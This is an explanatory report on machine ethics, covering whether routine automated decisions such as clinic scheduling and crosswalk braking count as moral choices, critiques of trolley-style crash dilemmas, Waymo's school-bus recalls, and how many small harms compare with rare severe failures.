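# Whether everyday AI decisions count as moral choices

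## What is the dispute about?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act ethically, as distinct from how people should build and use them. Its best-known examples are rare and severe, especially the self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and must hit somebody. Most automated decisions are routine, such as ranking applicants, flagging payments and filling calendars. Systems make these decisions many times an hour, and hardly anyone notices. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the field should focus on these ordinary decisions or on the severe cases. They also disagree about whether an ordinary automated decision is a moral choice at all.

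A clinic might use a program to fill cancelled appointments. A slot opens on Thursday morning, and two people on the waiting list could use it. One has waited longer. The other lives nearer and, judging by past attendance, is more likely to turn up. The program gives the slot to one of them and leaves the other with her old date, three weeks later. At a large clinic, it does something like this thousands of times a week. No member of staff looks at the individual case, and the patient who missed out never learns that an earlier appointment was available.

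Companies already sell products of this kind. In a press release, the American software firm OpenBots (2026) describes an engine that scores waiting patients on clinical fit, urgency, insurance, distance, and how likely they are to accept and attend. The company says the engine offers the slot to the top-ranked patient, moves down the list if there is no reply, and books the first who accepts, with no manual step. In a survey brief, the US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025) reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that scheduling was among the fastest-growing uses. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, a trade-press summary in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that use for scheduling grew by 16 percentage points in a year. Scheduling includes other tasks besides choosing between patients, so these figures do not show how many hospitals leave that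 choice to a program.

### How machine ethics became a field

The phrase "machine ethics" goes back to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins note in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). A research community formed around it much later. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired a symposium on the subject in November 2005, one of eight at the autumn meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Arlington, Virginia. The early work was varied, and the symposium's contents list (AAAI, 2005) includes papers on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a mobile robot built on utilitarian principles, and an attempt to mechanise deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission.

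Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, trace the field's philosophical foundations to that symposium. They describe machine ethics as the smaller branch of AI ethics, concerned with how the systems themselves can behave ethically. The far larger branch concerns how human developers should behave so that robots and AI systems do less harm. At the clinic, the questions for the larger branch would be whether the manager should buy the booking system, what to tell patients about it, and who should check it for bias. The question for machine ethics would be what the program should take into account when it ranks the two patients.

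Ordinary and severe cases have appeared together in this literature from the beginning. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit 2006) opens with a trolley case involving a driverless train. A trolley case is an imagined situation in which harm is unavoidable and the agent chooses who suffers it, knowing the outcomes for certain. A few pages later, the paper describes how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer flagged his account because the purchase looked suspicious, so the pump refused the card. Allen phoned the company and explained, and a human agent removed the flag. Allen and colleagues concede that being refused fuel is not usually of great moral importance, and they use the case to introduce a more serious one, in which an automated medical system denies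 someone a life-saving operation. A large part of the present dispute is whether small cases like the refused card deserve attention for their own sake.

### Two questions that need separate answers

In this report, an ordinary decision is an automated decision that a system makes often, with small stakes each time, and that people seldom notice. A severe failure is a rare event in which an automated system does great and visible harm. The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether ordinary decisions or severe failures should be the central problem of machine ethics. The second is whether an ordinary decision is a moral choice. People tend to answer the two together, as if answering one settled the other.

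Whether everyday AI decisions are moral choices is a separate question from whether machine ethics should pay more attention to them. A traffic light that gives pedestrians slightly too little time to cross endangers people every day, but nobody thinks it chooses to. Someone could similarly believe that an AI booking system makes no moral choices and still hold that machine ethics has badly neglected it, because the small harms add up. Someone else could grant that every booking is a moral choice and still want researchers to work on weapons and cars. People's daily decisions about whether to keep minor promises are moral choices if anything is, yet specialists in medical ethics have a decent reason to give much of their time to the end of life, since people mostly manage minor promises without expert help.

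The two questions are connected. Suppose the booking system makes moral choices only in the sense that its decisions affect people. Then fixing bad bookings is up to whoever designs, buys and supervises the system, and the problem, however large, belongs to the ethics of design and use. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, in their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, argue that a need for machine ethics is inevitable because autonomous machines are on their way and their actions are ethically significant, even when life and death are not at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls this kind of inference risky. The inference may hold if "machine ethics" only means designing machines with their effects in mind, but it does not show that a machine needs moral reasoning of its own. The encyclopedia seems right about the logic,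 and the dispute over artificial moral agents, which are machines that reason about moral matters without real-time human input, begins with this gap between affecting people and needing moral reasoning.

### Frequency, stakes and visibility

The phrase "everyday, low-visibility decisions" conflates how often a system makes a decision, how much depends on it each time, and whether anyone sees it. The booking system's decisions are frequent, minor and unseen, which makes it a convenient example but a slightly misleading one, because these properties don't always occur together.

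Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe Corti, an AI that listens in on emergency telephone calls, relates the caller's breathing and speech patterns to the risk of a heart attack, and presents the result to the operator, who decides what to do. Like the booking system, Corti works in the background, call after call, and the caller has little chance of noticing it. But a life may depend on any one of its outputs. In Allen's credit card example, the card company's computer also screens purchases routinely, and only a tank of fuel was at stake, but the man at the pump could see that his card had been refused.

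The differences matter because each feature raises a different worry. Frequency affects how much harm accumulates, stakes affect how much care a single decision deserves, and visibility affects whether anyone will correct a mistake. The credit card and clinic cases differ in visibility. Allen knew that something had gone wrong, had a number to ring, and reached someone who could fix it. The patient with the later appointment has no reason to complain because she doesn't know that anything happened.

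"Small stakes" describes only the typical booking, and the system fills the slot before anyone knows which bookings are not typical. New dermatology patients in the United States wait 36.5 days on average, according to a staffing company's survey that OpenBots cites. Another three weeks would be a nuisance for most of them, but it could be much worse for a patient whose mole is a melanoma, and her booking looks much like the others.

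### Three senses of "moral choice"

Much of the disagreement about ordinary decisions comes from the words "moral choice", which people use for at least three things.

A *morally significant decision* is one whose effects on others we can judge morally better or worse, whoever or whatever makes it. By this test, the booking system makes morally significant decisions all day. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest evidence, from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. Scheduling software often puts the patients most likely to miss appointments into overbooked slots, or into the slot just after one, to minimise a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. Race is not part of that sum, but patients in those slots tend to wait longer, and on the clinic's data the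 state-of-the-art method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than the others. A longer wait at the clinic is a smaller burden than three weeks on a list, but it still falls unfairly, even if nobody intends it to.

How a clinic uses a prediction matters as much as the prediction itself. In TriplePundit's *AI Is Tackling One of Healthcare’s Biggest Problems*, the British company Deep Medical says its software uses about 200 factors to predict who will miss an appointment. The clinic may respond with an extra reminder or a free ride to the hospital. The company also offers "backup booking", which fills slots that likely absentees would otherwise waste. The same prediction could therefore lead a clinic to offer a patient a ride or to book someone else into her slot.

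A *morally guided decision* is one that comes out of a procedure that weighs moral considerations. Whether the booking system makes any depends on how it works. A program that sorts the waiting list by date of referral weighs no moral considerations, though its rule may be fair. OpenBots lists clinical urgency among the things its engine scores, and urgency is surely a moral consideration when two sick people want one appointment. But a co-founder says that each opening goes to "the patient most likely to take it", which sounds more like a rule for filling appointments. The repair that Samorani and colleagues propose is a borderline case, as many real systems will be. Their revised program minimises the waiting time of whichever racial group is predicted to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. It removed the disparity at a similar cost to the clinic, and the versions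 that ignored race failed to achieve both. Fairness now shapes every schedule, but one could say that the researchers did the moral weighing once, when they chose the formula, and that the program only does the calculation.

An *answerable choice* is a choice by someone who understands its moral side and whom others can hold responsible for it. If a receptionist picks between the two patients, we can ask her why, and blame her if the reason is that one of them is a friend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional, "thick" notion of a moral agent requires knowledge of the world, control over one's actions, the ability to act on reasons, and a capacity for suffering or joy. An ordinary booking program doesn't meet these requirements, so the responsibility has to lie with people, though it may not lie with any one of them. Three-quarters of the hospitals in ASTP's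 survey reported that several entities were accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, but evaluating a model is not the same as being responsible for its effect on a particular patient.

Two people can thus agree on every fact about the booking system and still disagree about whether it makes moral choices.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

The field's standard vocabulary for these differences comes from the philosopher James Moor. His *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) classifies machines, whereas the three senses above classify decisions. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) restates the scheme for general readers.

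*Ethical impact agents* are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner be on time. The category is very wide and includes machines that do harm as well as those that do good. Moor imagines a date-comparing program with the millennium bug, which does good until the year 2000 and harm afterwards, though its code has not changed. Any booking system is at least an ethical impact agent.

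*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design. Moor's examples include the cash machine, which must pay out the right sum, and the cockpit device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. These machines represent no ethical principle; their designers thought about safety or honesty and built in suitable automatic responses. A booking system with a fixed rule that no urgent referral may wait more than two weeks would be an implicit ethical agent.

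*Explicit ethical agents* identify and process ethical information about a situation, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act *from* ethics, not merely according to it. His example is a robot that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and must decide whom to help first. He called sophisticated machines of this sort futuristic, but simpler programs can also qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using formal methods to estimate utility.

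*Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements and also have the features we usually ascribe to ourselves, such as consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human, and he names no machine. At the clinic, the full ethical agent would be the receptionist.

The categories line up only roughly with the senses of "moral choice". Impact agents make morally significant decisions, explicit agents make morally guided ones, and answerable choices need a full agent. But a full agent does not always weigh moral considerations, and a tired receptionist who reads the next name off the list hardly weighs any. The roboticist Alan Winfield thinks the step from impact agents to implicit ones is fairly small, the step from implicit to explicit agents, which engineers have only begun to take, is much bigger, and the step from explicit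 to full agents is huge.

Moor wanted the field to aim at explicit agents, because he thought that full agents might never exist and that implicit ones were too modest a goal. In the booking system, the difference between implicit and explicit agents would show in cases the rules don't settle. A two-week limit for urgent referrals handles the cases its designers foresaw. It doesn't help the system choose between two patients who are both within the limit, when one is sicker but missed her last four appointments and the other is less ill but has been in pain for two months.

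## Are crash dilemmas a good model for the ethics of self-driving cars?

Psychologists have run very large studies on crash dilemmas. In a typical case, a person steps into the road as a self-driving car approaches a narrow tunnel, too fast to stop. The car can carry on and kill the person, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Critics think such cases distract from harder and more useful questions that come up whenever a car approaches a pedestrian crossing.

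The tunnel dilemma is a trolley case because the collision is unavoidable, the car's action determines who is harmed, and the outcome of each option is certain. If any of these conditions is missing, the puzzle changes. If the car could stop, it should. If the steering had failed, there would be nothing to decide. If the wall had only a 30% chance of killing the passenger, most people would want to know that before they answered.

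### From a philosopher's puzzle to a question about cars

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, in an article about abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto one where a single person is working. Foot compared this with a case in which a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. The numbers are the same, but most people think the driver may steer onto the other track and the judge may not have the man executed. Judith Jarvis Thomson added further cases in 1976 and 1985, including one in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is to explain why we judge two such cases differently.

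Philosophers compare pairs of dilemmas to explain why people's verdicts on them differ. They leave out the victims' ages, who was speeding and how everyone came to be there, because those details would spoil the comparison. When engineers began to test self-driving cars, people started using the dilemmas one at a time to ask what a manufacturer should program the car to do. But engineers have to build cars for roads where such details are always present.

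### What people said they wanted

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, each with 182 to 451 participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

The researchers then asked what people would buy. Participants imagined themselves in the car with a family member and rated, out of 100, how likely they were to buy each model. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people, although the same participants still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that would sacrifice passengers received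 a median of 50 points for how moral it was, 50 for other people's cars, and 33 for their own.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Fewer people would die if every car minimised deaths, but each buyer would like their own car to be an exception. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but the last two surveys suggest that such a law could backfire. Most participants opposed it, and the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without the law to 21 with it. If self-driving cars are safer than ordinary ones, a law that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents. That conclusion rests on what people said about a product they could not yet buy, and the researchers warn that attitudes might change.

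*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put similar questions to a much larger public through an online game in ten languages, which collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 accidents. For each one, players saw two pictures, one showing the outcome if the car stayed on course and the other the outcome if it swerved, and clicked on the one they found preferable. The game varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed the probability that players would spare a character, averaged over everything else in the picture.

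Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones. Players also had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which the researchers labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

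The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, though the results do correlate with independent measures of cultural difference. It is less clear how to use the findings. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, whereas the players wanted such features to count. Awad and colleagues say that a government that gives children no special protection should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices some, but they do not say that governments must follow the players' preferences.

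### Four worries and the replies to them

In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued against treating crash dilemmas as central. He grants that they have four uses. Philosophers can compare them in pairs, as Foot and Thomson did. Psychologists can vary the details and record how judgements shift. Teachers can use them to start a lively discussion. Researchers have also used them to identify a social dilemma, in which people praise one kind of car but would buy another. But he objects that people also use them as a model of the ethical problems that self-driving cars raise, and he has four worries about that model.

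One problem with crash dilemmas is that a real car seldom faces an unavoidable collision while still being free to choose whom to hit. A car's systems tend to fail together, so a car that cannot avoid a crash may also be unable to steer towards one victim or the other. If the car works perfectly and a pedestrian appears without warning, it may have time to choose at low speed. But the harms are then unequal, because the car might kill the pedestrian, while swerving into a wall would probably only injure the passenger. At a speed that makes hitting the wall deadly, the car has little chance of choosing anything. Himmelreich calls this a tension and admits that it depends on engineering facts he cannot settle.

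The Moral Machine's example suggests how a dilemma could arise, because the car's brakes have failed but its steering still works. Himmelreich accepts that such systems are unlikely to always fail together. A choice between unequal harms is also still a choice, even if it is too messy for a psychology experiment. Still, his argument gives us reason to think that clean dilemmas, in which the car has full control and someone is certain to die either way, are rarer than the attention they get suggests.

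Crash dilemmas would not be unimportant just because they were rare. If cars drove 12 trillion miles in a year, an event that occurred once in 12 billion miles would happen about 1,000 times. Nobody knows the real rate. Drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they faced a dilemma, as Awad and colleagues point out, and survivors may not have realised that they did. Awad and colleagues argue that we need to agree on an answer in advance, however rare the cases are. Himmelreich does not rely on rarity, because rare situations will arise eventually and the car will have to behave in some way when they do.

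A car can respond to every crash dilemma, though, without anybody having decided whom it should hit. If its only emergency instruction is to brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane, its makers need not have ranked any victims. One can still ask whether that is the best instruction, but that question is about a general policy for emergencies, and answering it takes facts about braking distances and loss of control that the tunnel case leaves out.

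Himmelreich also worries that the dilemmas suggest a top-down approach to engineering, in which engineers write down a principle, such as saving the greater number, and the car applies it. In the bottom-up approach, a system learns its behaviour from examples, as neural networks do, and it can be very hard to explain why it made a particular manoeuvre. A car that learns to drive this way may have no obvious place to insert an answer to the tunnel case. The tunnel case also does not help engineers choose between the two approaches, although that choice has ethical consequences of its own.

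This worry seems weaker than the one about control. Engineers who train a system still choose what to reward and penalise, and which tests it must pass before it goes on the road. They could build an answer to a dilemma into the rewards and penalties or into the tests.

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that researchers misapply moral dilemmas when they use them to validate a machine's decisions, because philosophers never meant thought experiments for that purpose. Unlike a normal benchmark, such as a set of labelled photographs, a moral dilemma has no answer key, and the obvious substitute is whatever most people prefer. A car could then do well on the Moral Machine by sparing executives ahead of homeless people, which hardly anyone would accept as evidence that the car was ethical. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have legitimate uses elsewhere in machine ethics.

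Himmelreich's third worry is about public disagreement. In a trolley case, one person has to decide what is right. But people disagree deeply about such cases, and a society that puts self-driving cars on its roads needs an arrangement its members can accept despite disagreeing. He therefore considers the problem political, and thinks a moral theory that satisfied every philosopher would not solve it.

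Awad and colleagues come close to this view. They write that even a consensus among ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to ride in the cars, which is partly why they ran the game. But counting players' choices is a poor substitute for politics, because the players did not have to give reasons, hear from anyone who would bear the risk, or find a compromise. The German commission's rules differ from the players' preferences on age, and its members could defend those rules by appeal to equal treatment. That is a moral reason, which suggests that the political answer Himmelreich wants will still involve moral argument, since people who have to settle on a common rule need some view of what would be fair.

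The last and most serious worry is about uncertainty. In a trolley case the agent knows that a crash is coming and what each option will do. A real car can only estimate the probabilities of both. It may calculate an 80% chance that the shape ahead is a person, with no guarantee that swerving will miss her. Principles that seem clear when the outcomes are certain may not extend to risks. "Do not kill one person to save others" is clear enough in the tunnel case. It gives little guidance on a manoeuvre that adds one chance in a million to somebody's risk of death, and if it ruled out every such manoeuvre, nobody could drive at all. The legal scholar Barbara Fried wrote in 2012 that, of all the principles to come out of four decades of trolley problems, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk."

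Himmelreich adds that our intuitions about these dilemmas may be poor evidence, because we are used to judging familiar situations and the dilemmas are deliberately strange. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suspects that our reactions to trolley problems depend on features with no moral importance.

Geoff Keeling, in a 2020 defence of trolley cases, argues that they can inform the ethics of automated vehicles even if nothing quite like them happens on the road. Patrick Lin made a similar argument in 2014, that the cases simplify in order to isolate certain variables. Physicists learn from frictionless planes in the same way, but they also know how to add friction back into their calculations. Fried objects that moral philosophers have no settled way of accounting for the risk that their cases leave out.

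The other answer is to drop the assumption that outcomes are certain. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that their scenarios contained no uncertainty, and said that later work would have to deal with expected risk. The same three researchers later described a "statistical" version of the trolley dilemma, which concerns how a car shares out risk in normal driving. For example, when a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry occupies the next lane, keeping further from the cyclist means moving closer to the lorry. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the car's usual position each pass carries a risk of death of 3 in 100 million for the cyclist and 1 in 100 million for the passenger. If the car moves slightly towards the lorry, the risks become 2 and 1.5 in 100 million. No car has to choose between two people on any single pass, but over a billion passes, 30 cyclists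 and 10 passengers would die with the usual position, compared with 20 cyclists and 15 passengers with the new one. The change would save five lives overall, but five more passengers would die.

This answer keeps the valuable part of the trolley case, which is the question of who should bear a harm that somebody will bear. The surveys are relevant too, since buyers who want a car that protects them whatever the harm to others would presumably want one that passes close to the cyclist. But if this answer is correct, Himmelreich is also right about a good deal, because the important choice comes up during an uneventful journey, and a car makes it whether or not it ever crashes.

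### A crosswalk with a poor view

Himmelreich's examples are everyday situations: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a busy intersection, and a crosswalk where the car's view is limited. The crosswalk case seems easy, because the car should slow down if a pedestrian might be about to step out.

A human driver easily understands that instruction, but a programmer has to specify how much to slow down, from what distance and in response to what evidence. The right answer depends on whether another car is close behind and might not expect the braking, and on how likely pedestrians are in this neighbourhood at this time of day. People judge such things at a glance but could not write down how they do it. This is an example of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. The programmer's choice also becomes a policy, because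 every car with the same software will approach every crosswalk in the same way.

A self-driving car trained to copy human drivers would learn to stop less readily for some people than for others. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' behaviour towards people crossing the road varied with age, race and income, and others that found differences between places. Pedestrians would also behave differently around driverless cars. Someone who knows that the car will always stop can step out in front of it at will, which few people would risk with a human driver.

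Driving decisions also affect more than safety. A car that brakes heavily before every obscured crosswalk protects pedestrians but delays the traffic behind it. How sharply a car brakes and accelerates affects noise, emissions and wear, which are trivial for one car but considerable across a whole city. Himmelreich asks whether passengers who are late should be able to pay for a more aggressive setting. He also asks whether reliable driverless cars might let pedestrians cross wherever they like, and whether pedestrians would then have to signal that they intend to cross.

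The law can make matters worse. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost, so a manufacturer that wanted to limit its liability would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Thinking about the tunnel case would not reveal this problem, because the case doesn't mention the victims' incomes. This is probably Himmelreich's best example, because the unfairness is obvious once pointed out and exists even if no crash ever occurs.

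The psychology of such situations is less developed than that of crash dilemmas. Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and colleagues argued in 2023 that the trolley format cannot fill this gap because it leaves out low-stakes traffic situations and the character of the people involved. They propose placing participants in everyday traffic scenes in virtual reality and analysing their judgements with the agent-deed-consequence model. On this model, people judge an act by the character and intention of the person who did it, by the act itself, and by its results. For example, a driver who rolls through a stop sign while rushing a sick child to hospital, and hurts nobody, scores badly on the deed but well on the agent and the consequence.

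The proposal would produce evidence about the situations that cars encounter on the road. Like the Moral Machine, it would not settle how cars should behave, because a majority can be wrong about everyday driving as well as about crash dilemmas. It is also unclear what should take the place of the agent's character when the driver is a program. It could be the passenger's reason for hurrying or the manufacturer's intention, and the two could lead to different moral judgments.

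### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

The Moral Machine and Himmelreich's critique appeared before the public could ride in driverless taxis. Waymo first opened its fully autonomous taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The arguments can now be compared with some experience, and a US federal inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses is a useful example.

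All 50 US states require other vehicles to stop when a school bus has stopped for children, with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus, passing close to where students were getting off. NHTSA's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists the number of vehicles concerned as about 2,000.

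Waymo explained this two months later in a voluntary recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. With the remedy, the software no longer puts keeping out of the way ahead of staying stopped for the bus.

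The fault is the kind Himmelreich described. Two sensible aims, keeping traffic moving and protecting children, conflicted on an ordinary street, and the software prioritized the wrong one. Nothing in the filing suggests that anyone at Waymo decided that a bus driver's convenience outweighed a child's safety. The ranking appeared after a change to the prediction software, where few people would have looked for a moral problem. A public survey could not have found the problem either, because nearly everyone would have said the car should wait.

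That last point also supports the opposing view. When the law is clear and everybody agrees with it, a defender of trolley cases can say that it was an engineering problem and ethical analysis was unnecessary. This seems right about what the car should do, but less convincing about how to get the car to do it. Like "slow down at crosswalks", "stop for school buses" turned out to be simple to state but hard to reconcile with everything else the car is supposed to do.

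An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after the remedy was in place, shows a different difficulty. According to a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car's system then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The uncertainty was about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals, not about whom to protect, and trolley cases remove that kind of uncertainty by stipulating the facts.

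Five other cars passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car stood still. A system that had learned to copy the surrounding traffic would have broken the law sooner. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief claimed that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and mentioned that people in Austin had been illegally passing them more than 10,000 times a year. The school district had counted about two dozen violations by Waymo. But human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so we can't tell which is safer without a rate per encounter.

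The dispute soon became political in Himmelreich's sense. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, and a district spokesman told CBS News that the company refused. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district repeated the request in January 2026, by which time it had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. The two sides disagreed about how much risk to children is acceptable while a company improves its product, and about who gets to decide.

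In November 2026 NHTSA began a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's remedy had worked. The regulator said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that the original investigation closed the same week. By 20 November Waymo had announced two more recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a car's view of the police officer whose directions it was following. By then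 California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

None of these cases required a car to choose a victim. The closest recent case to a crash dilemma occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a girl ran into the street near her elementary school from behind a double-parked SUV and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Braking hard was the obvious response once she was visible. The choice that needed thought came a few seconds earlier, as the car passed an SUV that hid the pavement outside a school at drop-off time. Blad reports that NHTSA's investigation will examine how Waymo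 intends its cars to behave in school zones at such hours, including whether they keep to the posted speed limits.

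## Which matters more in sum, many small decisions or a few severe failures?

One driver brakes early at a crosswalk when a parked van blocks the view, and another barely slows. Himmelreich thinks human drivers need not dwell on such habits, because no reasonable driver's style makes much difference overall. A self-driving car's style does make a difference, because every car with the same software shares it. He wrote in *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, published in The Conversation, that "algorithms become policy." A choice too small to worry about once may matter a great deal when a program makes it billions of times. This argument from scale is probably the best reason for putting ordinary decisions at the centre of machine ethics.

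### One second at a crosswalk

Suppose a million cars each pass 20 crosswalks a day, which comes to 7.3 billion passes a year. The manufacturer can choose a brisk setting or a cautious one that takes a second longer on each pass. If the brisk setting adds a 1 in 100 million risk of injuring somebody on each pass, it causes about 73 more injuries a year than the cautious one. The cautious setting adds 7.3 billion seconds of travel time a year, or about 2 million hours.

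For a single car, the cautious setting adds about two hours of travel time a year, and the brisk one carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,700 of injuring someone. Many careful people would take that risk without thinking about it. But across all its cars, the manufacturer can be practically certain that the brisk setting will hurt dozens of people every year, though it can't know which people.

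The cautious setting adds about 28,000 hours of travel time for each injury it avoids, or a little over three years of somebody's life, counted around the clock. That seems like a lot of time to prevent a sprained wrist and very little to prevent a death, so it isn't obvious that the manufacturer should choose this setting. The car could always be made safer by going slower, so whoever picks the setting has to accept some trade-off between injuries and time.

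A million human drivers with the brisk habit would also injure 73 people a year, so the argument from scale does not show that automated driving does more harm than human driving. But with automated driving, somebody chooses for all the cars at once. The philosopher Johanna Thoma makes this point more generally. Drivers and doctors each decide separately, within limits set by laws and regulations, so nobody used to face the combined choice that a designer of artificial agents now faces. A designer can also correct a mistake everywhere at once, or try to, as Waymo did when it recalled its software over the school buses.

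### Adding a rare disaster

Now suppose the same fleet could also fail severely, such as through a faulty update that injures 100,000 people in a day. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected toll is 100 injuries a year, more than the 73 at the crosswalks. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 10, and the crosswalk setting is a much bigger problem. The expected tolls are equal when the chance is about 1 in 1,370.

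The ranking therefore depends on the yearly chance of the disaster, which is very hard to measure. The manufacturer could measure the crosswalk injuries by giving half the cars each setting and comparing them, and with billions of passes, a difference would probably show within a year or two. But the disaster may never have happened. Ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 1 in 4. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,370 by waiting alone would take about 4,100 disaster-free years with the same software throughout.

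Engineers estimate the chance of a disaster before one happens by working out how often each safeguard fails and how often all of them would fail together. But that calculation depends on assumptions about which failures are independent, and a mistake there can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a disaster would injure 100,000 people. An engineer is 99% sure that its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but allows a 1% chance that she has missed something and the real figure is 1 in 10. The expected toll is then about 110 injuries a year, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong.

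This is a good argument for taking severe failures seriously even when the official estimate is reassuring, but it can also support conclusions that the evidence doesn't justify. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 million of killing all eight billion people on Earth amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. No evidence could distinguish that chance from one a hundred times smaller, so the ranking would depend on how large a disaster someone imagined.

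Even with a reliable total, researchers would need to know how much of each harm they could prevent before deciding where to work. If changing a setting would prevent 73 injuries and nobody knows how to prevent the other 100, the smaller problem may be the better one to work on first. The opposite is also possible, because companies have their own reasons to reduce crashes that happen every week, while nobody may be working on a disaster that has never happened.

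### Effects too small to notice

Derek Parfit argued in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* that tiny effects can matter morally, and so belong in the sum, even if nobody can notice them individually. He imagined a thousand torturers. At first each torturer has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

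Parfit thought the torturers were obviously still acting wrongly. He concluded that an act can be wrong because of effects nobody notices, or because it belongs to a set of acts that together do serious harm. His case is puzzling because a thousand people share the work, and each can truthfully say that her button made no noticeable difference. Automation makes this part of the moral question easier, because a company that sets a policy for a million cars in effect presses all the buttons and can't make that excuse.

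Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances. If the designers of nuclear reactors ignored every one-in-a-million chance that a part will fail dangerously on a given day, they would fairly soon cause a catastrophe, because reactors have many parts and run for many days. The severe failure in this example comes from many small risks adding up, so it is hard to say which side of the dispute the example supports.

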